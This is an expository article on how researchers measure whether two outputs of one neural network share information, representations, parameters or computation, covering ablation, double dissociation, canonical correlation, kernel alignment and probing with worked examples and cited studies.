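# Measuring how much internal structure two outputs of one neural network share

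## What two outputs of one network can share

An artificial neural network often produces more than one kind of output. A game-playing program may choose a move and estimate its expected score, and a language model may judge a sentence's grammar in one request and add two numbers in the next. Researchers who study shared internal structure try to measure how much two such outputs depend on the same parts of the network. Neurologists asked a similar question about the brain long before anyone could switch off chosen parts of a trained network, and researchers still describe some of their methods in neurological terms.

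A network consists of simple units arranged in successive layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error of the output. After training, the weights stay the same and only the activations change from input to input.

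The activations of one layer form a vector, which is the layer's representation of the input. For a layer of three units, this vector is a point in a three-dimensional space with one axis per unit. In a trained network, a quantity that matters to the output may lie along a direction that combines several axes, such as the sum of two units' activations, rather than along a single axis. A set of directions spans a subspace.

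### Three ways to get two outputs

In the simplest design, the outputs share a series of layers, called the trunk, and each output has its own small block of layers, called an output head. The trunk turns the input into a representation, and each head turns that representation into one kind of output. *Multi-Task Learning for Sparsely-Labeled Time Series* (2026) writes the output for input x and task i as g_i(f_0(x)), where f_0 is the trunk and g_i is the head for that task. *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) traces the design to work by Caruana in 1993.

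Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, is a standard example. An actor head gives a probability for each possible action (the policy), and a critic head estimates the total future reward from the current state (the value). As Bista (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, engineers who train language models this way often attach a value head to the model, so these models have the same pair of heads. Bista also warns that the two heads may work better with different features, so training one can make the trunk less useful to the other.

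A network can produce two kinds of output from a single head if an instruction in the input tells it which to produce. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, trained a network with 10 input units, 100 units in a middle layer and 10 output units, and used one of the input bits to signal which of two mappings to apply. A prompt plays the same role in a much larger language model. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, gave 20 prompts to each of five models of about a billion weights. Some prompts called for connected text, while others tested comprehension of words and sentences or asked for repetition. Every reply comes from the same output layer, so the architecture doesn't show which internal parts each task uses. An output function is a mapping from inputs to one kind of output, whether that output has its own head or is selected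 by an instruction.

A language model can also give an answer and then explain it. The model writes text piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so its input already includes the answer when it writes the explanation. Some older vision networks have a similar layout. *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes "cascades" in which the output of one task's branch joins the input of the next. Because the answer is in the input, the explanation may draw on the internal values that led to the answer, or it may be a plausible story built from the question and answer alone, which a stranger could write after reading both. The wording of the explanation does not show which it is.

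### Information, representation, parameters, computation

"Sharing" can mean at least four things in these cases, and a measurement of one is easily taken for a measurement of another.

Two outputs have *information* in common at a layer when an observer can decode both from its activations, usually with a probe, a small model trained for the purpose. This is a weak condition. If a layer merely copied the pixels of a photograph of a dog beside a clock, a good enough decoder could recover both the breed and the time, although the network had worked out neither. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a suite of video games and gave the actor and the critic separate networks, so the actor's network had no value estimate to produce. Its representation nevertheless carried 37% more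 information about state values than a shared representation did, close to the critic's gain of 41%. This result is consistent with the actor using that information to pick its moves, but also with the information being a by-product, since situations that call for different moves may also tend to differ in value.

Sharing a *representation* is a stricter condition, because the same directions must carry both variables. Suppose a language model answers yes-or-no questions, and the activation along one direction in a late layer determines which word it outputs. One group of earlier units sets that activation on grammar questions, and a different group sets it on arithmetic questions, such as whether 7 + 5 exceeds 11. Comparing the two tasks at that layer would show heavy overlap, even though they share only the last step, from the direction to the word.

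Common *parameters* are weights that both outputs need. Take two inputs p and q, each between 0 and 1, and an instruction bit s. Let a unit compute

u = max(0, p − s) + max(0, q − 1 + s),

and let a single weight w carry u to the output. With s = 0 the unit passes on p; with s = 1 it passes on q. Set w to zero and both tasks fail, so a count of necessary weights puts w in the overlap. But one output depends on p alone and the other on q alone. They have w in common in the way that two conversations have a telephone line in common.

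Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a full-size version of this test on a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the 3,510 transistors of an early games processor, disabled them one at a time, and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of 1,565 others stopped none. The remaining few hundred mattered to some games but not others. All the transistors perform generic jobs such as adding binary digits, and the games differ because they are different programs. In this machine, the transistors a game needs are therefore a misleading guide to what it shares with other games. Games that need the same transistors are not necessarily alike, and a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs is not specialised for Donkey Kong.

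Two outputs share *computation* when the same causal steps, working on the same intermediate values, produce both. If both outputs depend on a subtotal that the network computes, changing only that subtotal should shift each output by the amount its own dependence predicts. Researchers who trace circuits, the sets of components causally responsible for a behaviour, look for this kind of evidence. A claim of shared computation also has to specify where in the network the sharing occurs. In a network with a trunk and two heads, every step of the trunk runs for both outputs, but some of those steps may matter to only one of them, and after the trunk the heads compute separately.

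### A worked example with three features

A layer small enough to calculate by hand makes these distinctions concrete. It holds three features, x1, x2 and x3, which vary independently around zero with the same variance, σ². The network has two outputs:

A = x1 + x2  
B = x2 + x3

A and B share only one feature, x2. That is half of the features either output uses, or a third of the features they use between them, so even a measure based on counting features depends on the choice of denominator. Because the features are independent, the covariance of A and B is the variance of x2, σ². Each output has variance 2σ². The correlation is therefore σ²/2σ² = 0.5, and a linear prediction of B from A accounts for 0.5² = 25% of B's variance.

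In this example the correlation happens to look like a fair summary of the overlap, but small changes to the example would make it misleading. If the outputs were x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, they would use the same two features and have zero correlation. If instead A were x1 and B were x3, and x1 and x3 tended to rise and fall together in the data, the outputs would correlate without sharing any features. Canonical correlation, which searches for the best-matching combinations of two sets of variables, addresses only the first problem.

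### Ablation, double dissociation and modularity

The direct way to find out what an output depends on is ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the network's activations or weights and seeing which outputs get worse. Roll and colleagues randomly multiplied each weight in a chosen block by 0 with probability s and by 1 otherwise, so s controls how severe the damage is, and s = 1 sets the whole block to zero.

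A damaged network can enter states that never arose in training, so Roll and colleagues treat their results as a stress test, not as a reading of what the block normally does. A lack of symptoms is also hard to interpret. In a model with seven billion weights, they detected symptoms only when they damaged several layers together, not when they damaged a single layer. Each layer probably does contribute something, but other layers can compensate when it is damaged.

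Ablating a feature or a direction in the three-feature layer means setting it to zero. The table gives the resulting mean squared error as a percentage of each output's variance.

| Removed from the layer | Error in A | Error in B |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 50% | 0% |
| x2 | 50% | 50% |
| x3 | 0% | 50% |
| the direction x1 + x2 | 100% | 25% |

Removing x1 harms only A, and removing x3 harms only B. This pattern is called a double dissociation. The American psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in 1955 for patients with brain damage, and Bullinaria gives a classic pair from the study of reading. The patient KT could read every regular word and every invented word he was given, but only 47% of irregular words. WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. One patient alone would prove little, because irregular words may just be harder. Two opposite patients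 rule out that explanation, provided that each does better than the other on one of the tasks. If one patient does better on both, the two may have lost different amounts of a single resource that the tasks depend on to different degrees.

Neuropsychologists inferred modules from such pairs, in this case one for stored words and another for spelling rules. Modularity here means the degree to which separable parts of a network carry out different functions. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used a different definition, which required a module to be innate, hard-wired and closed to outside information. Bullinaria notes that Coltheart's well-known definition includes none of these properties, and he suggests, half seriously, that modellers avoid the word.

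The three-feature layer shows why it is safer to treat sharing as a matter of degree. It produces a double dissociation even though both of its outputs depend on x2. A double dissociation proves that each output depends on something the other does not, but it doesn't rule out shared dependencies.

The pattern also may not show up in single units. Suppose the three units of the layer hold (x1 + x3)/√2, x2 and (x1 − x3)/√2 instead of the features themselves. The layer contains the same information, and the heads can still compute A and B exactly. But removing either the first or the third unit now causes an error of 25% in both A and B. A researcher who removed one unit at a time would find no dissociation, although removing the direction x1 or the direction x3 would still reveal it.

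### From patients to networks

Psychologists could damage trained networks at will, and the first results cast doubt on the old inference from a distinctive syndrome to a distinctive location of damage. Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, damaged a network that mapped written words to meanings and reproduced the errors of deep dyslexia, a disorder in which a patient may read "forest" as "tree". Damage to virtually any part of the network produced the characteristic pattern of errors.

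Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, went further with a related network. Cutting connections from the letters to the first middle layer mainly impaired its reading of abstract words, while cutting connections to a set of "clean-up" units, which tidied up the meanings, mainly impaired its reading of concrete words. Human patients show both patterns. Yet the network had no part dedicated to either kind of word. Concrete words had more active features in their meanings, so they relied more on the clean-up units. Bullinaria accepts the result and disputes only the label "without modularity", since the two damaged places could be called modules. Under either description, the two kinds of word use the same parts of the network to different degrees.

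Current work on larger networks uses the same test but ablates subspaces instead. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call a network modular with respect to two functions if ablating one subspace impairs the first function and preserves the second, and ablating another subspace does the reverse. They claim that engineers can then intervene on one computation even where no single unit specialises in it. They ran the ablations only in recurrent networks (networks that feed their own activations back in at each time step) trained on simple cognitive tasks, so for language models the claim is still only a reasonable expectation.

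### What depends on the answer

Whether someone can edit, remove or monitor one function without disturbing another depends on what the two share, and in the three-feature layer we can calculate the effect of each operation. If an engineer wants to remove A and keep B, the least disruptive edit overwrites x1 with −x2. This makes A always zero and leaves B unchanged, even though both use x2. But a probe could still use x2 to predict half of the original A's variance. To leave no linear trace of A, the engineer has to remove the direction x1 + x2, which removes 25% of B's variance. No linear edit that meets this goal can remove less, because that 25% is the part of B that A linearly predicts. Deleting every feature that A uses removes 50% of B's variance.

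The same overlap also affects monitoring. If a network computes A on some requests and B on others, an alarm on x2 that is meant to detect A will also go off for B, but an alarm on x1 will not. A language model's explanation of its own answer is also an informal monitor for the person who reads it. It can be a report of how the model reached the answer only if the steps that produced the answer also helped produce the explanation.

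## Comparing activations with canonical correlation and kernel alignment

We know which features each output uses in the three-feature layer, but a researcher studying a trained network starts with recorded activations. A common first step is to compute how similar two sets of activations are. Most measures of this similarity come from work that compares separate networks. Applying them to two outputs of the same network takes some care, because the most obvious comparison always gives a perfect score.

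### Canonical correlation, step by step

Canonical correlation and kernel alignment both compare the activations of two sets of units on the same n inputs. The activations of the first set form a matrix X, with one row per input and one column per unit, and those of the second set form a matrix Y. The sets may have different numbers of units, p and q (with p ≤ q), but each row of X must come from the same input as the corresponding row of Y.

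Subtract each column's mean, so that every unit varies around zero. Then compute the covariances within and between the sets:

S_XX = XᵀX/(n−1), S_YY = YᵀY/(n−1), S_XY = XᵀY/(n−1).

Now take a weighted sum of the units on each side, with weights w for X and v for Y. The correlation between the two sums is

ρ = wᵀS_XY v / √(wᵀS_XX w · vᵀS_YY v).

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weights that make ρ as large as possible. The denominator gets in the way, and whitening removes it. To whiten X, multiply it by S_XX^(−1/2), which gives new columns that each have variance 1 and don't correlate with one another. After the same operation on Y, the problem is to maximise aᵀMb over vectors a and b of length 1, where

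M = S_XX^(−1/2) S_XY S_YY^(−1/2).

A singular value decomposition of M solves this in one step. It splits M into a rotation, a stretch along each axis and a second rotation. The sizes of the stretches, called the singular values, are the canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, ordered from largest to smallest, each between 0 and 1. They are usually summarized by their mean, (ρ₁ + … + ρ_p)/p.

The canonical correlations stay the same if we replace X with XA for any invertible matrix A. A good argument for wanting this invariance is that the next layer multiplies X by its weights W, so changing X to XA and W to A⁻¹W leaves the network's output unchanged. But it also makes CCA count every direction equally, whether the direction accounts for most of the layer's activity or almost none of it.

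### Three ways to take account of variance

In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) remove low-variance directions before running CCA. They apply a singular value decomposition to each set of activations and keep enough of the largest directions to explain 99% of the variance. They had reason to think the rest was mostly noise. When they projected the activations of a 512-unit layer in an image classifier onto the 25 best-matching directions, accuracy was nearly the same as with all 512, without retraining.

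A hard cut treats a direction just above the threshold as fully important and one just below it as worthless. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, proposed a weighted mean instead. They had compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, and many canonical correlations were still changing after performance had settled, which suggested that those directions didn't matter to the task. Their projection-weighted CCA is

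PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|.

Here hᵢ is the i-th canonical variable of X, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the j-th column of X. A canonical variable gets a large weight if it accounts for much of the original units' activity. The weights come from X alone, so swapping X and Y can change the score.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) needs no canonical variables. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define its linear version for centred matrices as

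CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit in one set and every unit in the other. The same number has a second reading. For each set, make a table of the dot products between every pair of inputs, which records which inputs the layer treats as similar. As the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables. Other similarity functions, called kernels, can replace the dot product, but Kornblith and colleagues got similar results with a common nonlinear one in most of their experiments.

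CKA is a weighted form of CCA when both are written in terms of each set's principal directions. The mean squared canonical correlation adds up the squared overlaps between the directions of X and those of Y. CKA multiplies each squared overlap by the variances of both directions before adding them up, then rescales the total. A shared direction with a hundred times less variance than another in both sets therefore contributes ten thousand times less to CKA.

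### The three-feature layer again

Output A uses x1 and x2, and output B uses x2 and x3. Let X hold the first pair and Y the second, with all variances equal to 1. The only non-zero covariance between the sets is between x2 and itself, so M has one non-zero entry, equal to 1, and its singular values are 1 and 0. The mean canonical correlation is therefore 0.5. For CKA, the numerator is 1 and each norm in the denominator is √2, so the score is also 0.5.

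We can cut the variance of x2 to 0.01 without changing either output by storing x2/10 in the unit and making both heads' weights on it ten times larger. This doesn't affect CCA, because CCA whitens the activations. But the numerator of CKA falls to 0.01² = 0.0001 while the denominator stays close to 1, so CKA falls to about 0.0001.

In SVCCA, x1 now accounts for 1/1.01 = 99.01% of the variance of its set, so the 99% rule keeps x1 and drops x2. In the other set, it keeps x3 and drops x2. The remaining features have nothing in common, so the score is 0. This result depends on how the threshold is implemented. Raghu and colleagues describe it in terms of variance, but the formula in their appendix adds up singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. By that formula, x1 accounts for only 1/1.1 = 91% of the total, so SVCCA keeps x2 and the score remains 0.5.

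| Measure | Changes that leave it the same | x2 variance 1 | x2 variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | any invertible linear change | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | rotation, overall rescaling; other linear changes only if the cut keeps the same subspace | 0.5 | 0 |
| SVCCA, 99% of summed singular values | as above | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | overall rescaling | 0.5 | 0.09 |
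| Linear CKA | rotation, overall rescaling | 0.5 | 0.0001 |

A and B are the same functions in both columns, and their correlation is still 0.5. Two outputs can therefore need the same feature even when CKA or SVCCA gives a score near zero. The score in the last row would be badly misleading for someone trying to edit one output without harming the other.

Kornblith and colleagues defend sensitivity to variance on other grounds. Scale affects training by gradient descent, which tends to learn along high-variance directions first, and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar high-variance directions. To test the measures, they trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their initial weights, and tried to match each layer to its counterpart in another network by choosing the most similar one. The match was correct 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, at best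 15.1% with SVCCA, 11.1% with projection-weighted CCA and 1.4% with mean CCA.

The gap was specific to those networks. All the measures did reasonably well on the layers of translation models. For those models' activations after the residual connection (which adds a layer's input to its output), CCA, summarised by its mean squared correlation, scored 95.2% and linear CKA scored 73.6%. The test also depends on how well a measure identifies a layer's depth, which is different from detecting that two outputs use the same feature.

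### A layer always matches itself

When two heads, A and B, both take their input from the last layer of a shared trunk, the representation that serves A and the representation that serves B are the same matrix. With Y = X, whitening turns M into the identity matrix, so every canonical correlation is 1, and CKA is also 1. Neither calculation involves the heads, so both scores would still be 1 if the heads had random weights or used entirely different units.

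To learn anything, we need two different matrices. One option is to compare the layer with each output's logits, the raw scores that a network produces before it converts them to probabilities. Raghu and colleagues did this in the original within-network use of the method. They used a deep image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and picked five of its classes: fire truck, two similar breeds of terrier, and two breeds of husky-like dog. For each class, they computed the canonical correlation between its logit and successive layers. An early layer of such a network has a unit for every position in the image, so they used a Fourier transform to keep the calculation manageable.

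The curve for fire trucks rose much earlier in the network than the curves for the dogs, and the two curves for each pair of breeds were very close together. Raghu and colleagues concluded that the measure reflects the meaning of the classes, and that fire trucks are easier for the network to learn.

This shows when each output forms, but less about sharing. A logit is a single column, so it has only one canonical correlation with the layer, and the square of that correlation is the fraction of the logit's variance that a linear prediction from the layer can explain. In the three-feature layer, this fraction is 1 for both A and B. It would also be 1 for two outputs that shared no features, one using only x1 and the other only x3. CKA doesn't distinguish the two pairs either, since all four outputs have a CKA of 1/√3 = 0.58 with the layer when the features have equal variances. The two terrier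 curves could coincide because the classes depend on the same features, or because the network computes different features for each class at the same depth.

The score leaves out the directions of the weights used to compute it. These weights point along x1 + x2 for A and x2 + x3 for B, and the cosine of the angle between these directions is 0.5. When each output has several logits, the same comparison gives the principal angles between two subspaces. Raghu and colleagues also tested whether the directions found this way matter for the network's performance. They projected the last five layers of a smaller classifier onto the directions that best matched its logits, and could shrink each layer to 35% of its size with hardly any loss of accuracy.

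### Branches and instructions

If each output has its own branch of several layers, we can run both branches on the same inputs and compare the activations of a layer in one with those of a layer in the other. The same comparison works for an actor and a critic with separate networks, the design Garcin and colleagues studied.

A high score between branches is easy to get, though. If the first layer of each branch applies an invertible linear map to the trunk's output, CCA returns 1 even if the maps are random. A sensible control is to attach untrained branches to the trained trunk and measure their similarity. A network's architecture can also produce patterns in the scores. Kornblith and colleagues found a grid pattern when they compared the layers of an image classifier with residual connections, and they attributed it to the architecture. Activations just after the residual connections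 resembled one another, but activations inside the blocks that the connections bypass did not.

A low score needs a reference point too, because two networks trained for the same task don't match perfectly. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, worked this out for two-layer linear networks that learn the same rule from independent noisy examples. If α is the number of training examples per input dimension and SNR is the ratio of signal to noise, the correlation between what two such networks learn is

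ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) for α > 1.

With SNR = 1, this gives 0.91 at α = 11 but only 0.5 at α = 2, and it falls to zero as α approaches 1. Umar and Laio found the same dip in nonlinear networks and on real data, near the point where the network has just enough capacity to fit its training examples. They also found that better-aligned networks don't necessarily generalise better. So a similarity of 0.5 between an actor and a critic could be as high as the similarity between two actors. Checking this requires a second actor, trained from a different initialisation on different data.

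A language model with a single output layer has no branches, but it can process the same inputs under two instructions. A researcher can take a few thousand sentences such as "Nine dogs chases seven cats", and ask the model to judge the grammar of each one in one condition and add its numbers in the other. Row i of X comes from sentence i under the first instruction, and row i of Y from the same sentence under the second. These models process text from left to right, so if the sentence comes before the instruction, its activations are identical in both conditions and the score is 1 again. The researcher therefore has to put the instruction first, or record activations after the instruction.

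Much of the remaining similarity will come from the sentence itself, since the model has to represent the words under any instruction. A third condition, in which the model only copies the sentence, gives a baseline. If the activations for grammar are as similar to those for copying as to those for arithmetic, the score is little evidence of structure that only grammar and arithmetic share.

The comparison is also limited to activations. The unit described earlier passes on p under one instruction and q under the other. If p and q vary independently, its activations under the two instructions have a correlation of 0, although both tasks need its outgoing weight.

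### High scores without sharing

With n inputs, a weighted sum of n independent units can reproduce any list of n numbers, so two such sets of units can match each other perfectly whatever they contain. Kornblith and colleagues proved more generally that any measure invariant to invertible linear changes gives the same score to all representations with at least as many independent units as inputs. Layers of image classifiers often have more units than there are inputs.

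Canonical correlation overstates similarity well before this limit. If X and Y are unrelated noise, the expected mean squared canonical correlation is q/(n − 1). With 100 units on each side and 1,001 inputs, this is 0.1, which corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.32. With 201 inputs it is 0.5. CKA is also inflated, but less. For unrelated noise of equal variance, it is about p/(n + p), or 0.09 and 0.33 in these two cases.

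The best way to reduce the bias is to use more inputs. If more inputs aren't available, a researcher can reduce the number of directions first, as SVCCA does, or fit the canonical weights on half of the inputs and compute the correlations on the other half. For CKA, a researcher can use an unbiased estimator of the numerator and the norms. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) discusses the bias in CKA.

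All of these measures are built from products of activations, so extreme values have a large effect. Suppose two unrelated units each have a standard deviation of 1 on 1,000 inputs, and both jump to 100 on one further input. Because of that one input, their correlation is about 10,000/11,000 = 0.91, and the CKA of the two single units, which is the square of the correlation, is 0.83. Recomputing the score without the inputs that have the largest activations shows whether it depends on them.

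Rank-based measures are less sensitive to extreme values, because even an extreme value can only move to the end of the list. Umar and Laio use one, although their reason is that CKA and SVCCA detect only correspondences that a linear map can express. Their measure tests how well an input's nearest neighbours in one representation predict the distances in the other. If one branch holds x and another holds |x|, and x is symmetric around zero, the linear correlation is 0. But two inputs that are close in x are also close in |x|, so the neighbour-based measure detects the relationship. Neighbours in |x| predict distances in x less well, since 3 and −3 coincide in |x| but are far apart in x.

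Two branches can have correlated activations because both respond to the brightness of an image, even if they share no step after the pixels. Suppose one branch holds c + e1 and the other c + e3, where c is brightness and all three terms are independent with equal variance. Their correlation is 0.5, and it falls to 0 if we regress c out of both. When the suspected variable is a category, we can instead compute the score within each category. Kornblith and colleagues did this for an image classifier with ten classes and found that CKA within classes was similar to CKA over all images, so the similarity in that case didn't come only from both networks telling the classes apart.

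Every score needs to be compared with the scores that arise by chance. To estimate these, one can shuffle the rows of Y, so that each input's activations in one set are paired with a different input's activations in the other, and recompute the measure, including any truncation or selection of directions. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of chance scores. Shuffling preserves the number of units and the variances in each set, so the comparison reveals scores that are high only because there were too few inputs.

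Shuffling does not correct for the other two problems, outliers and brightness. It separates outliers that used to coincide and destroys any correlation due to brightness. Both effects lower the baseline, which makes the original score look more impressive than it should. Shuffling only among inputs of similar brightness, or of the same class, is a stricter test.

### One function, many representations

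Even a score that passes all of these checks describes only activations, and a network can have activations that its output never uses. For example, if we add a fourth unit to the three-feature layer, holding an irrelevant input z with variance 100, and set its outgoing weights to zero, A and B don't change, but the CKA between the old and new layers is only 0.02. CKA can also be high when the outputs are unrelated. Suppose one layer holds x1 and the z unit and is used to compute x1, while another holds x3 and the z unit and is used to compute x3. The outputs are unrelated, but the CKA between the layers is 0.9999.

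*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses this freedom completely for two-layer linear networks. Such a network multiplies its input by the product of its two weight matrices, and many pairs of matrices give the same product. The paper identifies four types of solution that reach the lowest possible training error. The first type includes every such solution, and the second includes only the least-squares solutions, which don't respond to input directions absent from the training data. In both types, the middle layer can take almost any form. The other two types use the smallest possible activations or the smallest possible weights, which fixes how similar the middle layer's responses to different inputs are.

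One task was to map items with random input codes to properties arranged in a tree, as in a classification of living things. In a least-squares solution, the middle layer had visible structure unrelated to the tree. In the solution with the smallest activations, the similarities between items reproduced the tree. In the solution with the smallest weights, they reproduced it only weakly, because the random input codes also affected them.

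Braun and colleagues then moved at random through the solutions for two different functions, comparing the middle layers as they went. Among least-squares solutions, the similarity scores were sometimes statistically significant and sometimes not. Linear prediction of one network's activations from another's could succeed even when the networks computed different functions. It could also fail when they computed the same function, if the predictor activations were task-specific and the target activations were not. Among solutions with the smallest weights, the scores were stable, and networks with the same function matched perfectly.

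Similarity becomes informative again when something restricts the network to task-specific representations. Braun and colleagues found that robustness to noise in the weights does this, but low error on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. The unit that holds z shows why. Noise in z doesn't affect the outputs, because the unit's outgoing weights are zero. But if we add a little noise of variance τ² to each of the layer's outgoing weights, the error in each output is τ² times the total variance of the layer, which is 3τ² without the extra unit and 103τ² with it. A network that has to tolerate noise in its weights therefore has to avoid large activations that serve no purpose.

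The proofs cover linear networks, and Braun and colleagues support them with simulations of nonlinear ones. Penalties on large weights, which are common in training, also favor task-specific representations, so there is some reason to expect them in practice. But a similarity score doesn't show how task-specific a given network's representations are. Two branches may have similar activations because they need the same variable or because both still carry information from the trunk that neither uses. Only an intervention on the activations can distinguish these cases.

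### Attention heads within one language model

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, used CCA to find which attention heads within a single language model behave alike. Each layer contains several of these heads, which are unrelated to output heads. They determine how much each earlier piece of text contributes to processing the current one.

They gave each model 400 reasoning questions, half about object attributes and half about spatial relations. For each head, they recorded the query vector, which the head matches against earlier text, and averaged it over the model's answer to get one row per question. They kept the directions that explain 99% of the variance, as in SVCCA, and ran CCA on every pair of heads. They then summed atanh(ρ) over all the canonical correlations instead of taking the mean. This function rises steeply near 1 (it is 0.55 for ρ = 0.5 and 2.65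 for ρ = 0.99), so the strongest correlations dominate the sum. They chose CCA over CKA because neuroscientists build maps of brain connectivity from correlations, and they don't claim it works better in general.

They then linked the most similar quarter of all pairs and measured how closely the resulting graph resembles a "small world", with tight local clusters and short paths between distant heads. Across six models, those with a higher index gave higher probability to the correct answers. But the order of the six also matches their size exactly, from 14 billion weights down to 1 billion, so size could explain the whole trend. Size can't explain a second result, which follows one model through seven stages of training. Its index on the spatial questions rose from 0.46 to 1.19 as its errors fell, although many other things also change during training.

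The better evidence comes from pruning, which removes weights to make a model smaller. Huang and colleagues spared the heads whose links lay mostly within their own cluster. After they removed 70% of the weights from an 8-billion-weight model, its average accuracy on a set of standard tests was 37.9%, compared with 27.6% for uniform pruning and 35.9% for the best competing method. The graph evidently contains information about which heads the model can do without, but this result doesn't establish whether two linked heads do the same job.

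The similarity score is a sum over directions, so it grows with their number, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that two unrelated heads keep 50 directions each. With 400 questions, Gaussian noise alone would give them a largest canonical correlation of about 0.66 and a total score of about 16. Two heads with 10 directions each and a true correlation of 0.8 in every one would score about 11, so the unrelated pair would get the link instead. The shuffled baseline would reveal this problem, but Huang and colleagues don't report one. They compare their graphs with randomly rewired ones, which tests the shape of the graph. The mixture of question types adds a second risk, since any two heads that respond differently to spatial questions than to other types will correlate for that reason alone. Shuffling questions within each type would address both problems.

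The result most relevant to what two outputs share comes from a side experiment in which Huang and colleagues rebuilt the graphs from school mathematics problems, science questions and a general knowledge test, then used each graph to prune the same models. The three graphs worked about equally well. On a 3-billion-weight model, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was between 49 and 51 with each graph and 71 with uniform pruning. That would make sense if different tasks organise the heads in much the same way. But the researchers compared only the pruned models, and quite different graphs could lead to equally good pruning. Comparing the graphs link by link would show whether the tasks do organise the heads similarly.

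## Probing for the information each output needs

CCA and CKA give a single score for two whole sets of activations, while a probe tests whether the activations contain one chosen variable, such as the part of speech of a word or the value of a position in a game. If we know which variables each output needs, we can probe for them one at a time.

### Training and scoring a probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations h of one layer, and labels each input with the variable of interest. The network's weights stay fixed. If the variable is a number, a linear probe predicts it as w·h + b, and training chooses the weights w and constant b to minimize squared error. If the variable is a category, the probe computes one such score per category and converts the scores into probabilities. The researcher then tests the probe on new inputs and compares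 its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common category.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method's use on language networks and its limitations. The main limitation is that an accurate probe shows that a layer contains the information but doesn't show that anything later in the network depends on it. In the three-feature layer, for example, where the outputs are A = x1 + x2 and B = x2 + x3, a probe for x1 + x3 would explain all the variance in that sum, even though neither output uses it.

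A probe's accuracy can overstate how much information the network's representation contains, because a flexible probe can memorise labels. To measure this effect, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned each distinct word a random part of speech, so every "dog" might be labelled a preposition. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

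ELMo is an early language model that gives each word a vector depending on its sentence. A linear probe on these vectors scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a middle layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Shrinking that middle layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second, perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first.

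Random tags are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task, so the ideal solution to the control is pure memorisation, unlike in real language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the network scored 74.48% on random tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Another method counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, which penalises a probe for memorising. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) argues that this measure doesn't need the careful tuning that accuracy does.

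A control works best when it targets a specific shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) could succeed just by recognising how far along a chain of reasoning a state came from, so the controls include random labels that are fixed for each position.

### Removing the information

To find out whether the network uses a variable, we can remove it and measure the damage. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, projected the probe's directions out of the activations, and repeated this on what was left until no linear probe could beat guessing. They then passed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

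Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. (In this version of the test the words were visible to the model, which is why the figure is so high.)

| Property removed | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
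| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

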